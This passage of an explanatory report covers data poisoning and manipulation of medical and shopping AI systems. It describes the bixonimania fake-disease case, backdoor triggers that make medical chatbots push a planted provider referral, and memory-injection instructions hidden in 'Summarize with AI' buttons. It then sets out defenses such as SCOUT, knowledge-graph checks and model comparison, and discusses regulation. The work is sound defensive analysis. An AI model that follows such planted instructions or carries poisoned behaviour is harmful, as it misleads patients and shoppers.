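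The argument is weaker for the hospital's assistant, because clinical systems are subject to malpractice law, device regulation and internal review. A hospital can also store the assistant's answers with the patient's chart, so staff could trace a wrong recommendation years later if they came to suspect it.

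## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

People already manipulate what chatbots and online shops recommend, but no public report confirms that deliberately poisoned training data has harmed patients through a medical model in use. In most known cases of manipulation, someone puts false material where a chatbot will retrieve it, in the memory an assistant keeps about a user, or in a shop's ratings and reviews. Of these, only ratings and reviews routinely become training data, because recommenders learn from them.

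Outsiders often find it hard to tell which channel a false claim came through, because a chatbot's answer can look the same either way. The best-known medical case has this problem.

### A made-up eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease called bixonimania. It was supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and its symptoms were sore eyes and discolored eyelids. She told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she had been teaching students where language models get their data. She wanted an example they could follow from a loose mention of a condition to a chatbot's answer.

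Her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium in March, then two papers on a preprint server in April and May. She did not run a large campaign, and she expected a human or automatic filter to stop the papers.

The papers contained many signs of fabrication that such a filter could have detected. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser," and his university and its city don't exist. The name of the supposed eye condition ends in "-mania," which doctors use for psychiatric conditions. The methods section stated outright that the paper and its 50 participants were made up, and the acknowledgments thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise.

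Chatbots treated the disease as real anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report by Chris Stokel-Walker in *Nature*, collects answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition." Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. One AI tool gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*.

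Some of the questions that produced these answers asked about bixonimania by name, and others asked about eyelids discolored by blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only red eyelids, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had rejected the more likely causes and mentioned long hours at a screen. So the chatbot was unlikely to suggest bixonimania first to a patient with sore eyes.

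One would expect this from the competition between true and false text. There is a vast genuine literature on conjunctivitis, but the only pages that mentioned bixonimania were the ones her team had written, so there was no accurate text to draw on when someone asked about it by name.

### Did training or retrieval carry it?

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result to training data from Common Crawl. The newsletter aicentral, in *Bixonimania*, also states that training pipelines took in the papers. Neither gives evidence for this explanation, and the dates of the earliest answers make it less likely.

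To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, dates Copilot's answer to April 13, 2024. The first preprint appeared on April 26, so the answer can't have come from either paper. It could have come from the blog posts, but they were only about a month old, and a developer normally needs many months to collect and filter pages, train a model on them and test it before release. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search service and could look pages up when someone asked a question, so retrieval of the blog posts is by far the simplest explanation. This is an inference that rests on one newspaper's date.

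The date also suggests that a couple of blog posts were enough to mislead Copilot. This weakens a popular explanation, reported in Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, that the papers misled the models because they were formatted like professional research. That explanation may still be true of later answers.

Later answers are harder to trace to either training or retrieval. According to Smithsonian magazine, ChatGPT might still have suggested bixonimania in 2025. By then developers had had time to train new models on pages from 2024, so either or both could have been responsible. Osmanovic Thunström mentions that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time. Researchers could test the effect of training separately by switching off web search and comparing a model trained on data from before March 2024 with one trained on later data.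 Osmanovic Thunström doesn't describe such a test in her interview.

The change in chatbots' answers during 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Around the time of *Nature*'s report in April, Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT called it probably made up or fringe. About a month later, Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes, and none mentioned the disease. When asked directly whether the symptoms could be bixonimania, all three said it wasn't real.

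A quick correction is consistent with retrieval, because a search could find the exposé as soon as *Nature* published it. But Google attributed the earlier answers to older models, and newer models may be better at recognizing an obvious fake. The press test was also small.

### The fake disease in a medical journal

The disease then got into the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. The paper, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* in November 2024, describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light and cites one of the fake preprints.

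The study mentions the disease in only one sentence, and its results don't depend on it. But the preprint seemed to explain the researchers' finding that patients with severe dark circles spent an average of 6.6 hours a day at screens, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. A real correlation can make both people and software more likely to accept a forged explanation.

The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the paper on March 30, 2026, sixteen months after publication. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), says that the paper contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and that the editors no longer have confidence in its accuracy or provenance. The authors disagree with the decision. According to aicentral, the journal acted only after *Nature* contacted it.

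Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers now take references from AI tools without reading them. If that happened here, a chatbot's false answer helped produce a peer-reviewed source that later chatbots could find. She says the citation made the models treat the disease as more real. That is plausible, since a search system may well rank a journal article above a blog post. But nobody seems to have measured the effect, and it isn't clear from the retraction how the reference got into the paper.

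People have also exaggerated the story. In May 2026, a widely shared thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. As aicentral points out, that number is OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day. The reports describe no patient who came to harm.

The case shows that several major chatbots relied on very few sources to repeat claims about an invented disease, but it doesn't show that anyone's training data was poisoned.

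### False claims in hospital notes

A much larger study tested how models respond to false medical claims placed directly in the prompt, where retrieved documents also appear.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published their study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center and others, it tested 20 language models with 3.4 million prompts. The prompts contained fabricated medical information in three kinds of text, which *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* lists as real hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media, and 300 scenarios that clinicians had approved. The models had to detect the misinformation and, in a second task, identify faulty reasoning.

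Particle.news' *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically* reports that the models failed to challenge the false claims about 46% of the time when they were written in clinical language, compared with about 9% in casual language. One example was the advice to drink cold milk every day for bleeding in the esophagus.

*Can Medical AI Lie?*, from Mount Sinai, the New York institution behind the study, gives smaller figures of nine leading models and more than a million prompts, perhaps because it covers only part of the data. If the 46% comes from discharge notes and the 9% from social media posts, the gap can't all be attributed to clinical wording, because the two groups may have differed in their claims as well as their style. A model may already have been trained on a social media myth and its refutation, while a false line added to one patient's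 discharge note is new.

Larger models tended to do better, though with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*.

The study concerns the text that models read when in use, not their training data, and the researchers did not change the models. If the hospital's assistant summarizes a false discharge note for the next doctor, it may well repeat the error, even with clean training data.

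### Paying for a place in the answer

Osmanovic Thunström warned that someone could use her method commercially, for example to promote expensive health products. Businesses in China already sell a similar service. In March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV reported in its annual consumer-rights programme on firms that are paid to get claims about a client's product into chatbots' answers.

The natural way to promote a brand covertly through chatbots is to publish many favorable articles and wait for chatbots to find them, which would be retrieval rather than poisoning of training data. Retrieval also suits clients better because they want results within days or weeks. An article that enters a model's pretraining data may have no effect until a new model comes out, if it has any at all.

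Influencing a chatbot through the pages it retrieves also takes far less material than influencing it through its training data. Suppose the shop's chatbot reads five web pages before it answers a question about brushes for coffee grinders. If two of those pages come from one seller, that seller has supplied 40% of what the chatbot reads on the subject, however large the rest of the web is. If the question names a product that nobody else has written about, the seller may have supplied everything the chatbot reads about it, as Osmanovic Thunström had for bixonimania.

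The same articles could later end up in training data, since crawlers collect them like any other page. Graf and colleagues' results with small models suggest that later training would remove most of such a preference, but nobody has shown what happens in the commercial Chinese chatbots. The broadcast is good evidence that the service is on sale, but it is much less certain how often the service works and how many shoppers buy the product as a result.

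### Planted memories

Many assistants keep notes about a user, such as a preferred language or an allergy, and reread them in later conversations. Anyone who can add a line to those notes can influence every later answer to that user without changing the model.

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported in *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* that companies were secretly trying to make AI assistants promote them. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a request for a summary and an extra instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. The researchers found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries.

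The attempts are well documented, and they came from ordinary businesses rather than criminals. Their effect is less clear, because Microsoft counted the instructions but not how many assistants changed their recommendations. An assistant may also refuse to store such an instruction.

A planted memory affects fewer people than poisoned training data, because it reaches only the person who clicked, and that person can remove it by deleting the note. But few people read their assistant's notes, and someone who asked for a summary months ago has little reason to connect it with today's advice. A shopper using a poisoned chatbot also has trouble tracing its advice to the cause, but has no list of saved notes to check.

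### Bought reviews

Sellers have paid for false ratings for much longer, and the evidence of real commercial effects is strongest for this practice. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studies sellers who recruited reviewers for their Amazon products through private Facebook groups. Typically, the reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a refund from the seller.

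The manipulation involved many kinds of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Their average rating and number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. To find out whether the manipulation itself increased sales, the researchers used a temporary change in how Amazon policed reviews, which affected how well the manipulation worked for reasons unrelated to any one product. They found that the manipulation caused a large increase in sales.

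After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This suggests that the bought reviews mostly promoted poor products that customers regretted buying. It is evidence against the view that fake reviews work like advertising for good but unknown products.

The purchase may affect a recommender more than the review does. The experiments with fake profiles used invented accounts, which a shop may detect and delete. In this market, a real person with a real shopping history buys and receives the product, so the purchase record is genuine except for the refund. If the shop trains its recommender on purchases, the false signal enters the training data, and deleting the review later doesn't remove it.

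This is the closest thing to routine data poisoning in commercial use, but the link from bought purchases to changed recommendations is still an inference. The study measured ratings and sales, and a product's sales can rise because shoppers trust its star rating, even if that rating has no effect on the recommender. Extra sales would still tend to move a product up any list ranked by popularity, and the real customers who followed would add genuine records to the false ones.

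### People who want to spoil the data

Some people poison training data openly, as a protest against AI companies that collect their work without permission. They usually want to make models worse in general or make scraping more expensive, and have no interest in a particular drug or brand.

Artists have had a tool for poisoning training data since January 2024, when a team at the University of Chicago released Nightshade. It alters pictures in ways people hardly notice, but an image model trained on them can learn to produce one kind of object when asked for another. In the team's experiments (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Nightshade*), fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a model's response to a chosen prompt. People downloaded the tool about 250,000 times in the first five days. The downloads reflect how many artists are angry, but they don't measure damage to commercial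 models, and no developer has publicly reported any.

Output from Poison Fountain and similar activist tools has reached Common Crawl, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found almost none of it in the filtered dataset they checked. Even finding a document in that dataset doesn't show that a model learned anything from it.

Activists might seem the most likely people to produce a confirmed case, because they would want to announce a success. Nobody has publicly done so, which is mild evidence that broad sabotage of large models is difficult. It is weaker evidence that an attack on one narrow topic is difficult, because such an attack needs fewer documents and the attacker would keep quiet.

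### Has anyone poisoned a medical model in use?

To confirm a case, investigators would need to find the false material in the model's training data, show that it changed the model's answers, and show that someone put it there on purpose. They would then have to link those answers to patient harm. No public case meets even the first three conditions. In the bixonimania case, the intent is beyond doubt, but nobody has shown that the pages were in a chatbot's training data.

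The silence is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, since harm from a poisoned model can easily pass for ordinary error or never reach anyone who would recognize it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that hospitals notice a fifth of poisoned models, trace a fifth of those to deliberate poisoning, and make a quarter of the traced cases public. The chance that any one attack becomes known is then

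0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.01.

If each attack independently had a 1% chance of being reported, the chance of hearing about none of *n* attacks would be 0.99ⁿ. That is about 61% for 50 attacks and 5% for 300. The lack of reports would then be fairly good evidence against hundreds of attacks, but almost no evidence against a few dozen.

There are better reasons to think such attacks are rare. Carlini and colleagues looked for anyone exploiting expired domains in image datasets and found nobody, although their search was limited. Also, someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a treatment or a product can publish a web page today and may see the result this month. Poisoning a medical model's training data takes longer, and the attacker may never learn whether it worked.

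## What catches poisoned data or a poisoned model?

Defenders have useful checks at every stage, but no single check reliably catches a narrow attack. A hospital can inspect its data before training, examine the finished model, and screen each answer before a clinician acts on it. Checking the data can stop an attack before it harms anyone, but only the later checks can find poison in a model that someone else trained.

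### Records of where the data came from

A provenance record gives the source, contributor and date of each item in a training set. It lets a developer limit how much any one source supplies, or retrain without a source and see what changes, but it can't show that a statement is false. The warfarin dataset, for example, had 59 contributors, so an analyst could fit the dose model 59 times, leaving out one contributor each time, and look for one whose records shift the doses unusually far. Refitting is quick for a simple regression, but pretraining a language model again for each source would take far too much computation.

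Abtahi and colleagues recommend keeping provenance records for models bought from a vendor and auditing the data used to fine-tune treatment assistants. They also suggest detecting groups of fake patients by looking for unusual patterns over time and checking that the records come from varied sources. These recommendations are sensible, but the paper doesn't measure how much poison they would catch.

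Filters are a weak defense against wrong treatment advice because the open ones score pages on writing quality, not accuracy.

### Words with too much influence

A trigger has to make the attacker's answer more likely, and a defender can try to measure that effect. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to clean fine-tuning data before the final training run.

One newer defense is meant to catch triggers that look natural in medical text. In one test attack, the word "fever" made a diagnostic model favor conditions related to hypertension. In another, questions about eyesight made a medical chatbot recommend a particular provider and give a link to book an appointment. Older defenses that search for out-of-place words tend to miss such triggers.

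SCOUT works in four steps:

1. Train a small temporary model on a balanced sample of the suspect data.
2. Take each training example that has the suspect answer, remove one word at a time, and record how far the model's score for that answer falls.
3. Average these drops for each word across all the examples, and mark the words with the highest averages.
4. Delete the examples that combine a marked word with the suspect answer, discard the temporary model, and train the real one on what is left.

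Suppose the temporary model gives "hypertension" a score of 4.0 for one patient's note. Removing the word "fever" lowers the score by 3.5, to 0.5, while removing "headache" lowers it by only 0.2, to 3.8. If "fever" has a similar effect in many notes, it is a likely trigger, because fever isn't normally a sign of high blood pressure.

Afane and colleagues tested the referral attack on seven small chatbots, the largest with about a billion parameters. They used about 10,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and poisoning rates of 5% to 10%. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, next to the lowest rate that any of four older defenses achieved:

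| Chatbot | No defense | Best older defense | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 68.4 | 46.9 | 41.2 |
| DialoGPT-small | 100.0 | 58.4 | 22.9 |
| OPT-125M | 74.3 | 39.8 | 34.6 |
| GPT2-medium | 30.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT2-large | 70.3 | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| DialoGPT-medium | 100.0 | 78.3 | 23.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 90.3 | 68.7 | 52.3 |

On average, SCOUT cut the success rate from 76% to 30%, but Pythia-1B still made the planted referral about half the time. The exact numbers are uncertain because the paper reports elsewhere that this attack peaks at 46%, which is inconsistent with rates of up to 100% without a defense. Preparing the data this way added 19% to 32% to training time in the tests on classifiers.

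SCOUT has two weaknesses that matter to a hospital. First, it needs the attacker's intended answer as an input. A hospital could check a diagnostic model with 22 possible conditions one condition at a time, but a chatbot can give any answer, so the hospital would already have to suspect a particular kind. In the referral attack, just counting the booking links in the training answers would probably have exposed the problem. Second, SCOUT marks the highest-scoring words by percentile, so it finds "triggers" in clean data too. A hospital can use it to clean a dataset but not to find out whether anyone poisoned it.

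SCOUT also seems poorly suited to detecting wrong advice that has no artificial trigger. The name of a disease should strongly influence which drug a model recommends, so a high score for that name doesn't indicate whether the drug is right.

### Fake profiles in a shop's records

A shop can look for accounts that behave unlike ordinary customers, or groups of accounts that behave too similarly. Crude fake profiles are easy to spot, such as an account that has rated every movie in the catalog, or a group of accounts that were opened on the same day and bought the same two products. Profiles that imitate normal behavior are harder to find, and the detector that Huang and colleagues tried missed about 30% of their fake profiles.

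That miss rate would still help the shop, because it makes the attack more expensive. In the earlier example, a seller needed four fake purchases to put brush B ahead. If each fake account has a 30% chance of escaping detection, the seller has to open about

4 / 0.3 ≈ 13 accounts

to keep four. Whether this stops anyone depends on the price of an account. For a product with thousands of genuine sales, it could turn an expensive attack into a hopeless one. For a grinder with 21 sales, nine more accounts are a minor cost.

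The shop can also start with a product and look at who bought it. If four of the 13 people who bought brush B with the grinder opened their accounts this month, that is worth checking, even if each account seems normal by itself. A new product or a successful advertisement can produce the same pattern, so the shop would have to investigate before deleting anything.

Neither approach works well against the refund schemes on Amazon, because the buyers are real customers and the seller can repay them outside Amazon's system. Amazon would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the groups where sellers recruit reviewers.

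### Questioning the finished model

The simplest check on a trained model is to ask it about the topics where a wrong answer would do the most harm. Nobody can test every topic thoroughly, so a hospital might start with dangerous drug combinations, children's doses, and rare drugs that few accurate documents describe.

How the hospital words its questions affects whether it detects poisoning. Poisoned models sometimes wrote a false capital while rating the true one higher, and *Misinformation Without Triggers* found no case of the reverse. In the bushfire experiment, when the request was for a public briefing, the false arson claim appeared in seven of nine answers from the poisoned models and in none from the controls. A hospital would therefore do well to ask for a treatment plan or a patient summary as well as a single fact.

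Asking the model to explain itself is much less useful. Churina and colleagues asked poisoned models to justify their false answers. One with 7 billion parameters had learned that helium has atomic number 4, and explained that helium has four protons, when it has two. Another, asked which animal with black and white stripes is related to horses, answered the okapi instead of the zebra and confidently described its coat. With much more poisoned training, the explanations broke down into repetition, but a hospital can't count on an attacker going that far.

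Comparing a model's answers in two languages might be an easy way to spot signs of poisoning. Churina and colleagues poisoned their models in English and then asked the same questions in Russian. Correct answers became rarer in both languages, but the English answers moved toward the planted falsehood, while the Russian ones more often became unclear. Clean models also answer differently across languages, so someone would first have to measure how often they do.

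None of these questions will expose a backdoor unless they happen to contain the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for defenders who want to search for the trigger directly. It contains about 800 backdoored models, which differ in size, poisoning rate, kind of trigger and planted behavior. The defender may inspect the weights and knows which behavior would be worrying, but has no training data or trusted clean model and can't be sure that the model is poisoned. These conditions are close to those a hospital faces with a downloaded model, and much harder than those in most of the experiments described here, which compare a poisoned model with a clean twin.

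### Unusually large weights

Yang and colleagues found a possible trace of poisoned fine-tuning in the weights of the models they had trained on discharge notes. They had fine-tuned their open models with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and add a correction. Leaving out a constant factor, the tuned model replaces a weight matrix *W* with

*W* + *BA*,

where *A* and *B* are much smaller matrices that training fills in. The team compared adapters for Llama-3.3 70B trained on 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned answers. The more poison in the training set, the larger the biggest values in the matrices, especially in *B*. One explanation is that harmful advice lies further from what the model already does, so it takes a larger correction to produce.

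That explanation also suggests that the check could raise false alarms, since a model trained to follow a hospital's unusual but legitimate local protocol might have large weights too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that without a clean baseline, nobody can tell whether one model's weights are too large. The smallest amount of poison in this comparison was also half of the training set, and a few dozen bad examples would presumably affect the weights much less.

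The team then tried to weaken the attack by shrinking the adapter. They replaced each value *x* with

*x*(1 − α*e*⁻ˣ),

and chose α so that the result resembled the weights of the clean model. At best, this lowered attack success on X-ray advice from 100% to 72%. It did less on the other tasks, which were easier to attack in most of the models. Nearly three-quarters of the attacks on the most favorable task still worked, so this is some way from a usable repair.

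The size of the improvement is also puzzling. Adapter values are normally tiny, and when *x* is close to zero, *e*⁻ˣ is close to 1, so the formula shrinks every value by roughly the same share, α. The largest α the team tried was 0.016. It would be surprising if shrinking an adapter by about 1.6% undid more than a quarter of the harmful recommendations. Another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

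### Rewording the question

Yang and colleagues had more success with paraphrasing. When GPT-4o reworded each input before it reached the poisoned model, attack success fell by an average of 42.7% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and 16.9% for Llama-3.3 70B (presumably percentage points). They also suggest using paraphrasing for detection, since a recommendation that changes when the same patient is described in different words may indicate a problem.

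This probably works because of the wording of the training set, even though these models gave harmful advice without a trigger. For each task, every example asked the same question in the same words and changed only the patient. The models may have learned to connect the harmful advice partly with that exact wording.

An attacker can remove the connection by varying the wording during training. When Yang and colleagues did this, paraphrasing lowered attack success by only 10.5% for GPT-4o and raised it by 1.1% for Llama. Clinicians phrase their questions in many ways, so a training set based on real questions might defeat this test even if the attacker did not know about it.

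### Checking answers against known medical facts

A hospital could have a second language model judge each answer before a clinician sees it. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones, and reported an accuracy below 1%. This probably means that GPT-4 accepted almost every malicious answer as clean. It can't be ordinary accuracy on a two-way choice, because guessing would score 50% and reversing GPT-4's verdicts would make them right over 99% of the time. GPT-4 is old, and a current model might do considerably better.

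The New York University team that planted false vaccine articles took a different route. Its check compares each answer with a medical knowledge graph. NYU Langone describes this as fact-checking against fixed relationships. In general, such a check works like this:

1. Software picks out the medical terms in the answer, such as a drug and a disease.
2. It turns each claim into a link, for example "insulin treats low blood sugar."
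3. It searches the graph for that link, allowing for synonyms.
4. If the graph contains no such link, the software flags the answer.

In this example, the graph would connect insulin with high blood sugar, so the software would flag the answer and could show a pharmacist which claim had failed.

The check doesn't require anyone to guess which topic was poisoned. It doesn't need the training data or the weights either, so it works with any model, including a commercial one. According to NYU Langone, it runs in nearly real time on consumer-grade hardware. In a simulation, it flagged 91.9% of malicious content (its sensitivity).

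Sensitivity says nothing about how many sound answers the check also flags. Assume, for illustration, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Out of 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, the check flags

0.919 × 100 ≈ 92 harmful answers and

0.10 × 9,900 = 990 sound ones.

Among 10,000 answers, the check catches 92 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags 990 sound ones, so only about one flag in 12 is a real problem. A pharmacist can find those 92 by reading the 1,082 flagged answers instead of all 10,000. But a busy clinician who sees about eleven false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, the check would flag only 99 sound answers, and nearly half of all flags would be right. If harmful answers were also ten times rarer, there would again be about eleven false alarms for each real one.

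Some harmful answers contain no false link. Of the attacks that Yang and colleagues tested, advice to combine ibuprofen and warfarin is the easiest for a graph to catch, provided that the graph records dangerous interactions. Unnecessary scans are harder to catch, because an MRI does help diagnose many conditions. An answer that advises a particular patient against a vaccine may contain only true statements about side effects but badly exaggerate their importance. A graph may also contain little about a rare or new drug, so correct advice about it could trigger a false alarm.

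The graph must also be trustworthy. In the Scorpius experiment on drug rankings, one forged abstract was often enough to make a drug look relevant to a disease. A hospital that builds its graph automatically from new papers could import the same false claim into both its model and the graph used to check it. Expert review slows updates to the graph but makes it much harder to poison.

Abtahi and colleagues suggest building similar limits into medical software from the start. They cite Dynasmile, an orthodontic program that reduces a video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements. If poisoning made it misplace a landmark, a simple rule would catch the error if the position was anatomically impossible, but not if it was only a few millimeters off.

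### Comparing several models

If an attacker has poisoned one model, others should disagree with it. MEDLEY, the defense that Abtahi and colleagues propose, would run several different models on the same case and show clinicians where they differ instead of merging their answers into one. (The name stands for Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity.)

For a treatment assistant, the hospital might compare GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and some medical models. For an X-ray reader, it might compare the current version with the previous two and with products from other vendors. The hospital would first record how often the models disagree in normal use, then watch for changes, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients.

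The pattern of disagreement could help identify its cause. If all the vendors' new models agree with each other but differ from the old versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one vendor's model differs from all the rest, it is worth investigating.

This idea is reasonable, but nobody has shown that it works against these attacks. Abtahi and colleagues call their configurations theoretical and unvalidated. They leave open how much the models would cost to run, how many alerts they would produce and what share of those would be false alarms. They also warn of alert fatigue, in which clinicians start to ignore warnings because too many are false.

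The approach depends on the models making different mistakes. Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs and data are unlikely to share a weakness. This is a fair assumption for a hospital's own fine-tuned model, because an insider's false examples would affect only that model. It is less convincing for poison on the public web, because developers use many of the same pages. A clinician who asked several companies' chatbots about bixonimania in 2024 would have found that they agreed, though perhaps because they retrieved the same web pages rather than because they were trained on them.

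Comparing different chatbots' answers would also work badly for the shop, because unpoisoned chatbots could recommend different cleaning brushes. The shop would do better to compare a new version of its own chatbot with the previous one and investigate any sudden rise in recommendations for brush B.

### Attackers who know about the defense

Of these checks on a language model, researchers tested only paraphrasing against an attacker who had prepared for it, and paraphrasing lost most of its effect. Afane and colleagues leave such attackers to future work. NYU Langone's account of the knowledge-graph check mentions only a simulation with poisoned models, and MEDLEY hasn't been tested against any attacker. The success rates for these defenses are therefore better read as how well they work against someone who isn't trying to avoid them.

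How much this matters depends on what the attacker can see. A seller promoting a brush in an online shop can see from the recommendations that an attempt has failed, and try again. Someone who plants false articles for a model's next round of pretraining may wait a year for the result and never learn which check removed them. Secret or frequently changed checks should therefore remain more effective against someone planting articles than against the seller.

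### Can a poisoned model be repaired?

The safest repair is to remove the bad data and train again. If the poison arrived during fine-tuning, this can take fairly little computing power. Yang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on eight graphics processors. A hospital that has kept its adapter separate from the base model can delete the adapter and get back exactly the model it started with. Poison from pretraining is harder to remove because only the developer can retrain the base model, at enormous cost, and someone first has to work out which of the training documents were false. Good provenance records would make those documents easier to find.

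Repairs that need fewer resources try to change the poisoned model directly. Churina and colleagues reversed up to 56.8% of the flipped answers by copying layers from a clean copy of the model into the poisoned one. Copying three neighboring layers didn't reliably do better than copying the best single one. Because the method needs a clean copy of the model, it is more useful for studying the damage than for fixing it.

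More training on unrelated clean text may not help either. Souly and colleagues found that such training slowly weakened a backdoor, but it doesn't always weaken a false belief. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them for another 2,048 updates on text that left out the affected countries. The number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

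Training on the true capitals worked much better on the facts themselves. After 2,048 updates, the poisoned models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons. But they still failed in the guessing game, where the model answers yes-or-no questions that narrow down eight cities. The repaired models reached the right capital only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for picking a city at random and 88.4% for clean models given the same extra training. A hospital that tested its model only on the corrected facts would miss this kind of failure.

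The repaired models rarely returned to the false capitals, which came up in only 25 of 825 games, but their yes-or-no answers had become nearly meaningless. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of those where it wasn't. The correction itself seems to have caused much of this. Compared with the same amount of unrelated training, it lowered the poisoned models' accuracy by between 27 and 72 percentage points more than it lowered the clean models' accuracy.

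This experiment was unusually harsh because the false statements replaced true ones and swapped the countries' capitals with one another, so the correction had to fix a whole set of facts at once. In a second version, the researchers added false statements but kept the true ones. Correction then restored the facts in 98.8% of comparisons, and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%.

The second version is closer to what most attackers can do, because someone who posts false articles can't delete the accurate ones. A hospital might therefore expect a milder loss than the first version suggests. But both results come from a single small model family with three runs each, and when the researchers corrected Llama and Gemma models, even the clean copies lost some of their ability to make decisions. After a repair, the hospital would need to test the model on whole treatment decisions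 for patients it hasn't seen, as well as on the corrected fact.

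## Which laws and official guidance apply?

A medical AI assistant can fall under product-safety law, which requires its developer to provide evidence of safety before sale. Shopping chatbots and recommenders fall mostly under consumer law, which penalises deception after it happens.

### Rules for medical systems

These are the main texts for the developer of an assistant like the hospital's:

| Text | Binding? | Evidence the developer should have |
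|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from August 2, 2028 for medical devices | Records of accuracy, robustness tests and security measures, including measures against poisoning where appropriate |
| US device law, Section 524B | Yes, for devices that can connect to the internet | A plan for handling security flaws and a list of software components |
| US quality rule, Part 820 | Yes | Records of software validation and risk management |
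| US cybersecurity guidance for devices, February 2026 | No | Security design and test documents for the application |
| US draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | No, still a draft | Descriptions of the data, model, validation, security controls and monitoring |
| US and allied guidance on AI data security, May 2025 | No | Records of data sources, hashes, digital signatures and suppliers' certificates |

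Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their output. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the article lists data and model poisoning among the weaknesses to address, but only where appropriate and in proportion to the risk. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an outsider who plants web pages better than a clerk whose job is to enter patient records, although a court could reasonably decide that the clerk was not authorised to enter false records.

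An AI product counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. RAPS, an association for people who work in medical regulation, takes this test from *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), the European Commission's guidance on how the AI Act and device law fit together. Software that informs treatment decisions normally needs such an assessment. But EU device law exempts many devices that a hospital makes for its own use, so a hospital that fine-tunes its own assistant might fall outside Article 15.

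The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's start date for medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also moved the date for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

Many systems may be exempt even after the start date. If a developer sells one unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling the model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. Retraining on new patient records could introduce more poisoned data, but it is unclear whether it counts as a significant design change.

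The Commission also has until August 2, 2027 to specify where existing product law makes parts of the AI Act unnecessary. It may limit Article 15, among other articles, but only where the other law protects people at least as well. Abtahi and colleagues argue that EU device law does not specifically require adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system. If they are right, the Commission would have trouble justifying an exemption from Article 15's poisoning provision.

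They make the same complaint about the AI Act, where it is only half right. The Act does require measures against poisoning, but it doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, calls for documented error rates, robustness reports and cybersecurity tests. The certification company Kiwa, in *AIB 2025-1 MDCG 2025-6*, adds data sources and separate, justified datasets for training, validation and testing. A developer could supply all of this for a model that gives the wrong drug for one rare condition, because neither list requires anyone to check that condition.

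Developers of general-purpose models, which a hospital might adapt, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must publish a summary of their training content, but a summary of the main sources wouldn't reveal a few hundred forged documents.

### The American approach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses poisoning most directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to Blue Goat Cyber, a security company that works with device makers, the draft lists poisoning as one of seven examples of AI risks that cyber threats can affect. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and the FDA's device center had put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its guidance agenda.

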